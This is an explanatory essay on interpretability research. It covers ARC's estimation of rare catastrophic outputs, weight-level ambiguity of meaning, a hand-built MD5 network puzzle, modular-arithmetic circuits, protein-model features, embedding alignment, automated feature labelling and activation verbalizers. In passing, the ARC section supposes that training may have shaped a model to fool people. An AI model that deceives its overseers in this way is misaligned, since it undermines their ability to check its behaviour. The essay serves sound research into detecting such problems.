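The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to predict what a network will do without producing an explanation that people can read. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes describing a network's structure in a formal language and giving the description to an algorithm that estimates the network's average output. The description could be as long and as incomprehensible as the network. Sharkey and colleagues' standard for understanding requires people to predict a network's behaviour, but here the algorithm would make the prediction.

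Running a network on many random inputs is the usual way to estimate its average output, but this usually misses rare events. ARC gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Estimating that directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million in total. The calculation depends on how the conditions combine, so it doesn't require knowing what they are about.

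Sometimes a unit's average output can be calculated without running the network. For example, a unit might compute 3x + 4y and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and y are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then 3x + 4y follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 2.

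ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the behavior of whole networks from their weights. Its algorithm carries an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer, correcting for the main ways it differs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using about as much computation as N random tests, it could sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

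However, these networks were untrained and had random weights, so they contained no learned algorithm to find. Training creates structure that the approximation would miss. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about this structure, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that researchers there don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

The weights alone may not be enough to recover a network's algorithm. Most cryptographers believe that any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording structure as it forms. For a chatbot, this could mean following a process driven by enormous amounts of human text, which is awkward for an interpreter meant to know nothing about people.

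The estimator also needs a description of the inputs. If x and y had averaged 10 instead of 0, the same weights would have produced an average output of about 70. ARC points out that analyzing a chatbot's weights can't reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so somebody has to measure those frequencies. ARC considers it safe to learn them from samples because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so.

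The description could consist entirely of numbers, but it would still contain a lot of world knowledge, because a detailed statistical description of what people write is nearly a language model. The estimator could still lack parametric knowledge, because people would supply the description along with each target network. They would also have to supply a definition of catastrophe. For that, ARC suggests a detector built from copies of GPT-5, which has broad world knowledge.

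## Recognising what a recovered structure represents

A program recovered from a network's weights can be correct in every line and still not show what the program is about. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 11 modulo 12, which means that counting starts again at 0 after 11. Given 9 and 5, it outputs 2. The network could be part of a scheduling program, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It could equally be part of a music program that numbers notes by semitone (the step from one piano key to the next), starting with C as 0. A is then 9, and five semitones above A is D, which is 2.

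If both networks started from the same weights and trained on the same table of sums, their final weights would be identical. To tell them apart, an interpreter would have to look at where the numbers come from and how the answers are used. Uneven training data might leave a trace. For example, a network trained on real melodies could be more accurate for common musical intervals than for rare ones. But an interpreter would need to know which intervals are common to understand this pattern.

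### Why the weights leave the meaning open

The numbers inside a network are even less tied to a meaning than its inputs. Suppose one part of a network passes two numbers, p and q, to the next. A developer could change the first part to pass p + q and p − q instead, and change the next part to recover p as half their sum and q as half their difference. The activations at that point would change, but the network's outputs would stay the same.

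This works for any change that a later step can undo. If one part of a network computes activations f(x) from an input x, the rest computes an output g(f(x)), and T is any invertible map, then:

g(f(x)) = g(T⁻¹(T(f(x))))

The right-hand side describes a network that behaves the same but has relabelled activations T(f(x)). Real networks allow less freedom than the formula suggests, because undoing a complicated T might take extra layers. But a developer can always swap two units along with their connections, or double a unit's activation and halve the weights that read it, without changing the network's behaviour. So no hidden activation is labelled as representing an hour or a pitch.

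Even the meaning of the input and output symbols can be ambiguous. Given an addition table with 12 unlabelled symbols, an interpreter could find 0, because adding it changes nothing, but four different numberings fit the table. Suppose the symbols are the 12 pitches, numbered in semitones from C. Multiplying each number by 7 and taking the remainder after division by 12 gives another numbering that fits, in which C, G, D and A become 0, 1, 2 and 3 (the circle of fifths). A rise of five semitones from A still leads to D, because the rise becomes 11, and 3 + 11 = 14, which wraps round to 2. An interpreter therefore can't tell from the table alone which symbol stands for one semitone, or for one hour on a clock.

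Meaning therefore has to come from how a network connects to things outside it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build this into a definition. In their example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera. The network contains a model of the robot's position if:

position(room) = readout(activations(camera(room)))

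The readout must be simple, because a complicated one could compute the position by itself. The room and the camera are outside the network, so nobody could check the equation from the weights.

For modular addition, every term in such an equation is mathematical, so an interpreter without world knowledge could fill them all in. Li and colleagues contrast this with a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracks whether the reviewer is pleased. The left-hand side of that neuron's equation is a person's judgement of the reviewer's mood. An interpreter that knew nothing about moods couldn't produce these judgements, but it could still test the equation if someone supplied them.

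### A hash function in disguise

Recognising a structure can also be the quickest way to work out what it does. Before its shuffled-network puzzle, Jane Street published one in which it gave solvers a complete network, including the weights, and asked them to find out what it did. The network took a short text as input and returned 0 for almost everything, including the sample input, "vegetable dog". The firm later described how a university student called Alex solved it.

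All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex could see that someone had built the network by hand. The last two layers were fairly easy to read. They compare 16 numbers from the rest of the network with 16 fixed numbers. If v is one of the computed numbers and x is the fixed number for that place, the layers calculate:

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so the formula gives 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they aren't:

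| v − x | ReLU(v − x − 1) | ReLU(v − x) | ReLU(v − x + 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it gives 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

Alex now knew which numbers the rest of the network had to produce, but not which text would produce them. He rewrote the network as a set of equations and inequalities and had a solver search for a text that worked, but the solver never finished, so he simplified the network. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units only copied a number forward, so he merged them with the units they copied. He also merged units with identical inputs and removed the ReLU wherever its input could never be negative. These changes cut the network from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still never finished.

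Next he calculated the largest value each unit could reach. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he switched to a solver designed for yes-or-no variables. In a day it reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but got no further.

Alex then reasoned that an interesting puzzle should have a solution but resist brute computation, so its maker had probably chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. The best-known examples are hash functions, which turn a text into a short code of fixed length. Alex noticed that the layer widths repeated a 48-layer pattern exactly 32 times. He asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions used 32 blocks of computation, and learned that nearly all of them did. So he fed texts to the network, computed several common hashes of the same texts with ordinary software, and found that one of them, MD5, matched the numbers arriving at the last layers.

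Alex had a copy of MD5 to compare against, so he could match units to the algorithm's variables by searching for the same values. He also found a bug that Jane Street hadn't known about. For long inputs, the network stored the length incorrectly, for example as 384, 0 instead of 128, 1 (which means 128 + 1 × 256). The bug didn't help him reverse the function, and he found the answer by guessing. Hints in the puzzle suggested two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of 10,000 common words without success, but a longer list contained the answer.

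Much of this took only formal knowledge, including the equality test, the merging of units, the limits on their values and the idea that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Knowing MD5 is closer to world knowledge, because particular people chose its steps and Davidad's octopuses would presumably have chosen others. The guess that led to MD5 depended on knowing that people who make puzzles want them to be solvable, reuse famous functions and leave hints in their own language.

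An interpreter with only formal knowledge could have reached the 75,000 units. It could also have found MD5 if someone had supplied a library of hash functions and told it to try them all, since the comparison is mechanical. Jane Street says some solvers got further from the structure alone, working out the circuit that does MD5's additions, which carries digits across about 20 layers. But finding the two words required a dictionary.

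Programmers reading ordinary code also rely on knowing its subject. In *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge*, Shaft and Vessey (1995) recorded the thoughts of 24 professional programmers as they read programs. The programmers tended to start with an idea of what a program was for and check it against the code when they knew the subject area, but worked more from individual lines up to the program's purpose when they didn't. An interpreter without world knowledge would have to work up from the details nearly all the time, without the variable names that usually help programmers.

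### When the missing knowledge is mathematical

World knowledge helps little in interpreting some networks, including those that add with a Fourier transform. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually added the rest almost perfectly, so it must have learned a general method.

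The method places numbers round a circle, like hours on a clock face. Modulo 12, the number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. For inputs a and b, the network computes:

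cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, but if k is 1, the numbers next to the correct answer score 0.998, so the correct answer barely stands out. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

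An interpreter that found the circle might conclude that the network's task involved angles or compass bearings, when the angles are only part of its method. The method doesn't depend much on the form of the inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

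Researchers have disagreed about whether all networks add in this way. Some networks seem to average the two points on the circle (the "pizza" method) instead of adding their angles (the "clock" method). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. When they renumbered the inputs separately for each neuron, much as the circle of fifths renumbers pitches, neurons that had looked different had the same shape.

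The proposed algorithm is a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the theorem says that any number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. The sum 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and the only number in that range that does the same is 2, which is the answer modulo 12. The networks' version uses groups of numbers that are close together after renumbering, so it works even modulo 113, which is prime and so has no factors like 3 and 4 to divide by.

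Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two of these shuffles and has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Combined this way, the shuffles form what mathematicians call a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices.

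Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. In their account, neurons test where individual cards end up. Suppose a neuron tests whether the top card finishes at the bottom. The first shuffle moves the top card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to the bottom. The neuron gives the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, then adds the two values. The total is 0 exactly when the two positions are the same, which means the top card reaches the bottom. There are 25 combinations of card and final position, and the results of all 25 tests identify the combined shuffle.

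Stander and colleagues found this only after noticing that one neuron took a few distinct values, which corresponded to a particular subgroup (a set of shuffles that is itself a group). A program could then compare every neuron with all 156 subgroups of the five-card shuffles. So recognising the structure depended on knowing fairly advanced algebra, which Stander and colleagues describe as uncommon in machine learning research.

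Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. They tested each explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Running all 14,400 pairs of shuffles also gives the accuracy, but understanding the network should make it possible to guarantee it with less work. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every pair. They say that they understand only about half of the networks they trained.

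They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked the way the coset account describes, and the effects were in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore pass an intervention test and still be wrong, so these tests are better at ruling out explanations than confirming them.

Theory can sometimes predict what an interpreter will find. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified network that squares numbers instead of applying ReLU and is trained on the full table of combinations. They proved that each neuron almost certainly settles on one of the basic building blocks of the group's matrices. Everyone involved in these disputes had plenty of world knowledge, but none of it was relevant, and an interpreter that knew a lot of algebra and no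 history might have done better.

### Naming features in models of living things

Models of proteins and DNA are a harder case, because what their features represent depends on how life happened to evolve. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a protein language model learns to predict. People can't usually tell what a feature means by looking at the chains that activate it. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, about a model trained on DNA, points out that even experts struggle to read DNA directly. Researchers therefore compare features with databases in which biologists have recorded what different regions of proteins and DNA do.

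*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used sparse dictionary learning to expand the 320 neurons in each layer of a small version of the protein model ESM-2 into about 10,000 features. It then compared the features with 433 concepts from the protein database Swiss-Prot. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept well, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of a layer's original neurons matched, covering 15 concepts.

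They measured each match with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside labelled regions, and recall is the share of the labelled material on which it activates. One feature activates on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase region (part of an enzyme that rearranges DNA). Its precision is perfect, but the regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a whole region as found if the feature activated anywhere in it, which raises recall and F1 to 1. This rule is sensible, but choosing it took some judgement about what the label is for.

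When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched the Swiss-Prot concepts, so the matches in the original model reflect something it learned. Hundreds of features in the shuffled model still each matched a single type of amino acid, which only requires recognising one input symbol.

Once someone has chosen the scoring rule, a program can do the comparison without knowing what an enzyme is. It could report that feature 1,503 matches column 212 and leave people to read the column's heading. An interpreter without parametric knowledge of biology could therefore name these features, but only where a database already has an entry.

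Most features have no matching entry in existing databases. Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of Simon and Zou's features. *RumiFold* (2026) used a much longer list of 9,276 concepts on a different protein model and labelled 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. A larger share of features can be labelled in models of gene activity in single cells, although *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) still found no database annotation for 41–55% of them. These figures come from different models and labelling rules, so they are weak evidence of which model is easier to interpret.

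The databases have gaps partly because biologists have to do slow experiments to fill them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms contained only about 350 patterns as of 2025.

Researchers can ask a language model to describe the features that remain, as Simon and Zou did with Claude. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of a larger protein model, but such descriptions draw on a language model's extensive knowledge of biology.

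Another approach is to look at which features activate together, since the annotated features in a group might suggest what the unannotated ones represent. In the single-cell models, 95–98.5% of the unannotated features were in groups that also contained annotated ones. But nearly all the features fell into only 6 to 12 groups, so this overlap was almost inevitable. Nobody had checked the suggested meanings by experiment.

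An unlabelled feature could represent undiscovered biology, or it could be an accident of how the dictionary was trained. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai et al., 2025) proposes using features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. Biologists would have some advantage over an AI without general world knowledge in thinking of hypotheses, but both would need experiments to find out which were true.

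### Matching one network's representations to another's

Labels may also transfer from one network to another. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If so, the distances between one network's representations of different things should be similar to the corresponding distances in another network, even though the numbers that make up those representations look unrelated.

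Matching two networks is like lining up two maps of the same country that show towns as unnamed dots. One map may be rotated, but the towns are unevenly spaced, so it fits over the other in only one way. This wouldn't work for the circle in a modular addition network, because its points are evenly spaced and the circle looks the same when turned by any number of steps.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a translator between pairs of encoders, using a million texts for each encoder and no text in common. One part of the training rewarded translations that another network couldn't distinguish from the second encoder's real embeddings. Other parts required an embedding to return to its starting point when translated there and back, and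 required the embeddings of similar texts to stay similar after translation. In a test on one pair of encoders, leaving out either the round trip or the similarity requirement reduced the translator's accuracy from 91% to 0%.

Accuracy means how often the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in its batch. It ranged from 82% to 100% in the main tests, where random guessing would almost never succeed. The results were less reliable for unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy was 100% for some pairs of encoders but 1% for others. On pairs that included CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of text. For one pair, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the first encoder, but 1% with 10,000.

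This is impressive evidence that networks share structure, but aligning two networks doesn't by itself show what that structure represents. If two maps have no names, lining them up can show that dot 14 on one is the same town as dot 203 on the other, but not which town it is. Jha and colleagues assume that they can run one of the encoders on any text they choose. To find the topic of an unknown text, they translate its embedding into that encoder's space and see which topic's name has the closest embedding. They also assume they know that the hidden material is text and which language it is in.

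An interpreter without world knowledge could match a recovered structure to the closest reference entry and report that entry's number, and people could then look up what the entry means. The reference entries would still have to come from a model that had learned about the world and from people who knew what data it had been given.

Matching is harder between networks trained on different kinds of data. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that vision models and language models are much less alike than two models of the same kind. Some methods therefore start with a few known pairs. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), which connects language models to other kinds of data, uses 10 pairs. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) cites a recent method that uses none, so the pairs may be unnecessary.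 The names will still be necessary, because at least one of the two networks must handle something that people can already read.

Most of this work matches representations of whole texts or images. Nobody has shown that matching can be used to name the individual features inside a chatbot. Matching also can't be used to name a feature that has no counterpart in the reference model. For example, if a protein model had learned a pattern that biologists had never noticed, no other network's labels would include it.

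## Naming features from examples of when they fire

The usual way to name a feature in a language model is to read the texts that activate it and work out what they have in common. Large models have too many features for people to do this by hand, so researchers use other language models. World knowledge should help more here than in any other part of interpretation. Researchers have compared labelling models of very different sizes, which gives some evidence about how much of that knowledge is needed.

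### How labelling and scoring work

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much older GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to the features that sparse dictionary learning finds in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the target network and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, highlighted the tokens that activated it, and asked a language model (the labeller) for a short description of the pattern. One of their example labels is about positions in American football, especially the tight end.

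A second model, the scorer, then reads the label and some new text. It can't see the real activations, and has to predict how strongly the feature activates on each token. If p is the predicted activation and a is the real one, the label's score is the Pearson correlation between them:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict them.

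The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose we test two imperfect labels on four words, with invented activations:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "the word stop" | Predicted from "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "don't stop" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" in "won't stop" | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "stop" in "bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
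| "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first label is too broad and the second is too narrow, but both score 50/√(75 × 100), or about 0.58. If the test leaves out the bus stop, the broad label's score rises to 1 and the narrow label's falls to 0.5. Researchers often score labels mainly on the texts that activate a feature most. These texts contain few near misses like the bus stop, so the method tends to favour broad labels.

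Paulo and colleagues also used a test called detection, which takes less compute. The scorer only has to say whether an excerpt activates the feature at all. Random guessing is right about half the time.

### Larger labellers

The first labels were mostly poor. Bills and colleagues found that more capable labellers scored higher, but even GPT-4 did worse than people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, treating each label as a prediction of when the neuron would activate. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so about a third of the predicted activations didn't happen and the labels missed half of the real ones. Intervening on the neurons produced no evidence that they played the causal role their labels implied.

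With better methods, the choice of labeller seems to matter only modestly. Paulo and colleagues compared three models and a person, and reported these median scores:

| Labeller | Detection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Person | 0.74 | 0.36 |

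The person labelled only 100 features. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their instructions for the larger Llama, so Claude might have done better with instructions tuned for it. Still, the smallest model's labels scored closer to the best labels than to random ones. Showing the larger Llama 40 excerpts instead of 10 raised its detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, nearly as large a gain as using a model about nine times the size.

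Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compared six labellers. For one of their measures, clarity, a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the score depends on how often these activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. If they do so in 80% of comparisons, clarity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Average clarity was 0.39 for labels from a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 0.51 with 3 billion, 0.50 with 8 billion and 0.54 with 70 billion. GPT-4o did best, at 0.61.

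Small score gaps between labellers are weak evidence that one labeller is better. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For detection on one target network, the figure was 0.85 when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini Flash as the labeller, but only 0.07 when the labeller stayed the same and different examples were drawn. A feature's score therefore depended far more on which examples were drawn than on which of the two models wrote the label. Averages over many features were steadier, so the gap between the two Llamas may be real, but the 0.01 gap between the larger Llama and Claude means very little.

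### Small labellers trained for the job

A small model can do much better with training. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a report from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, scored them all, and trained GPT-4o-mini to produce the best ones directly. They then used the trained model to label all 458,752 neurons of one type in an 8-billion-weight Llama, at a cost of about 5 cents per neuron. They also trained another copy of that Llama on labels for 8,000 of the neurons. This copy scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o-mini that had produced its training labels.

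Choi and colleagues also compared the trained GPT-4o-mini with one of the report's authors on 100 neurons. The model's labels averaged 0.61 and the author's 0.55. The comparison slightly favored the model, which submitted the best of 25 attempts, while the author made about three per neuron. The scorer had also been trained on labels like the model's. With a scorer that hadn't been, the model still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. The average in Bills and colleagues' original work was 0.151, but for a different target network and different texts.

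Training a labeller to raise one score can make its labels worse in other ways. Puri and colleagues found that many of Transluce's labels scored well on predicted activations even though the neurons also responded strongly to unrelated things. Puri and colleagues' own labels were slightly less clear but fitted natural text much better.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained labellers with 8 to 27 billion weights and compared them with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These labellers take a feature's direction as input instead of example texts, so they are a kind of verbalizer (a model that turns activations into text). They were first trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's labels. Each labeller then wrote several labels per feature, another model wrote texts to fit each label, and further training favoured the labels whose texts activated the feature most.

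The trained labellers beat both larger models on all six layers in a test of how reliably texts written from a label activated the feature. On one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama, the trained labeller scored 58%, Claude 56%, GPT-5 54% and GPT-4o-mini 34%. However, the test is similar to what the labellers were trained on, and the larger models had no such training.

### What a match would prove

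A trained 8-billion-weight model can match GPT-5, so labelling those features to the standard of that test doesn't require everything GPT-5 knows. But the smaller model may still need its own world knowledge, which it picked up from enormous amounts of web text before anyone trained it to label features. One label from He and colleagues' system concerns the commissioning of Royal Navy ships, and another names the programming language Dart. A few thousand example labels can teach a model how specific a label should be, but it probably didn't learn about the Royal Navy from them.

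He and colleagues also built each labeller from the chat version of its target network, so the labeller probably had nearly all of the target's world knowledge. Their result fits the view that a labeller needs about as much world knowledge as its target and no more. If so, a small labeller, however well trained, would struggle to name a frontier model's features.

Comparisons between ordinary models of different sizes also don't isolate the effect of knowledge. The larger Llama knows more than the smaller one, but it is also better at noticing patterns and following instructions, and any of these could explain its higher scores. Puri and colleagues' smallest model often failed to give its answer in the required format, which has nothing to do with knowledge. Clarity rose from 0.53 with no worked examples of labelling in the instructions to 0.61 with 20, even though such examples mainly show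 how to do the task. That increase is most of the difference between the 8-billion-weight Llama and GPT-4o.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. *SAGE* (2025) changes the procedure, comparing two ways of producing labels while keeping GPT-5 as the labeller. To change only the labeller's knowledge, researchers would need a pair of twins like those in the test for separation described earlier, and none of the comparisons above includes such a pair.

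Average scores could also hide the effect. Suppose 1 feature in 100 is about American football, and a labeller that has never heard of the sport has its detection score on those features fall from 0.74 to 0.51, no better than a random label. Its overall average would fall by only about 0.002. A labeller with no world knowledge would lose far more, but not on every feature. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) sorted 140 features that distinguished good summaries from bad ones, using labels written by a small Google model. About 26% concerned numbers or quantities, and 15% code or markup.

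Puri and colleagues tested one labeller that uses no world knowledge. It relies on TF-IDF, a formula that picks out words that are common in one set of texts and rare elsewhere. Applied to the texts that activate a feature, it produced labels with an average clarity of 0.42, about the same as the 0.43 for labels from Neuronpedia, a widely used public database where language models write the descriptions. Labels from Puri and colleagues' own carefully designed method averaged 0.57.

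The scorer in this test was GPT-4o mini, which has plenty of world knowledge. It can infer from a list such as "tackle, guard, tight end" that the subject is football. So, as with the spam detector's keywords, an interpreter without world knowledge could supply the words and leave the naming to someone else. This would work less well for a feature whose examples, such as sarcastic remarks, share a meaning but few words.

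### When a familiar category misleads

World knowledge can also lead a labeller to the wrong answer. One neuron that Choi and colleagues labelled activates on text in several languages. A candidate label about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron responds mainly to spelling, which an interpreter could notice without knowing what the words mean.

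A more famous example comes from Cammarata, who first had the idea of using GPT-4 to label neurons. Researchers had long cited a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata disputes that reading in the essay arguing that networks are already clean. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cats and cars.

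If so, knowing about cats and cars made the neuron harder to understand. An interpreter that had never heard of either might have compared the shapes and found the V sooner. It could then have tested this by showing the network other objects with V shapes, and cats and cars with the V removed.

Other examples in the essay suggest that an interpreter benefits from knowing more. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An interpreter that didn't already know the abbreviation would have to discover that the two are used in similar contexts, or follow the neuron through training, to see the connection. The labelling tool matters too. Some of the apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron described earlier came just before the word "boat", and an automatic tool missed this because it used only the preceding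 text.

The essay has had a mixed reception. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, called it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much.

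These objections mostly concern how far the argument extends beyond individual neurons, and a better explanation of the cat-and-car neuron doesn't answer them. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If combinations matter a lot, an interpreter could label every neuron correctly and still not know what the network uses those neurons for.

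## Translating activations into language

A verbalizer takes activations as input and either describes them or answers questions about them, whereas most of the labellers described above work from examples of text. Nearly all verbalizers are language models with extensive world knowledge. A correct answer may therefore come from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge, while an interpreter without world knowledge would have to get it from the activations.

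### How a verbalizer receives activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods, Patchscopes and LatentQA. Patchscopes needs no training when the verbalizer and the target are copies of the same model. For example, after the target has processed a text ending in "United States", researchers copy its activation (a long list of numbers) at the last word. They then run the verbalizer on a prompt such as "The currency of this country is" and replace one of its own activations with the copied one. The verbalizer continues computing from the copied activation as it would from its own. If the method works, it completes the sentence with "dollar".

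If the two models differ, the same numbers can mean different things in each, so researchers have to fit a conversion. The conversion multiplies the target's activation by a grid of numbers and adds a constant to each result.

LatentQA trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. In one training example, the activations come from a conversation about logical paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer mentions the paradoxes. Researchers know the right answer because the conversation includes instructions that reveal it. The verbalizer receives the activations for every token in the text, so it has much more information than it does with Patchscopes.

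### Matching the verbalizer without any activations

Li and colleagues used a test from earlier research that asks six kinds of question: what currency a country uses, where a food comes from, which sport an athlete plays, what position an athlete plays, which company makes a product, and which constellation a star belongs to. The verbalizer received activations from a text that mentioned the subject of the question, such as the country or athlete, and had to give the answer.

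They then gave the same questions to a model that received no activations, only the text that the target had read. They did this for two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each acting as its own verbalizer. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

| Method | What the model receives | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations for every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
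| Patchscopes | The activation for one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No verbalizer | The text itself | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading the target's activations was no better than reading its input. Li and colleagues also scored Patchscopes generously. It produced a separate answer for each layer of the verbalizer where the activation could be inserted, and they marked it correct if any answer was right.

The verbalizers in the first two rows were not given the text, so they must have got some information from the activations, but they may have recovered only the words. To test whether the words would be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from activations and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama. The Llama averaged 0.64 again. A verbalizer could therefore pass the whole test by recovering the words "United States" from the activations and supplying the currency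 from its own world knowledge.

Researchers call information privileged if it is available from a network's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. A verbalizer can do well on the test without privileged information, so a high score doesn't show that it reads information stored in the target network.

### Facts that only the target knows

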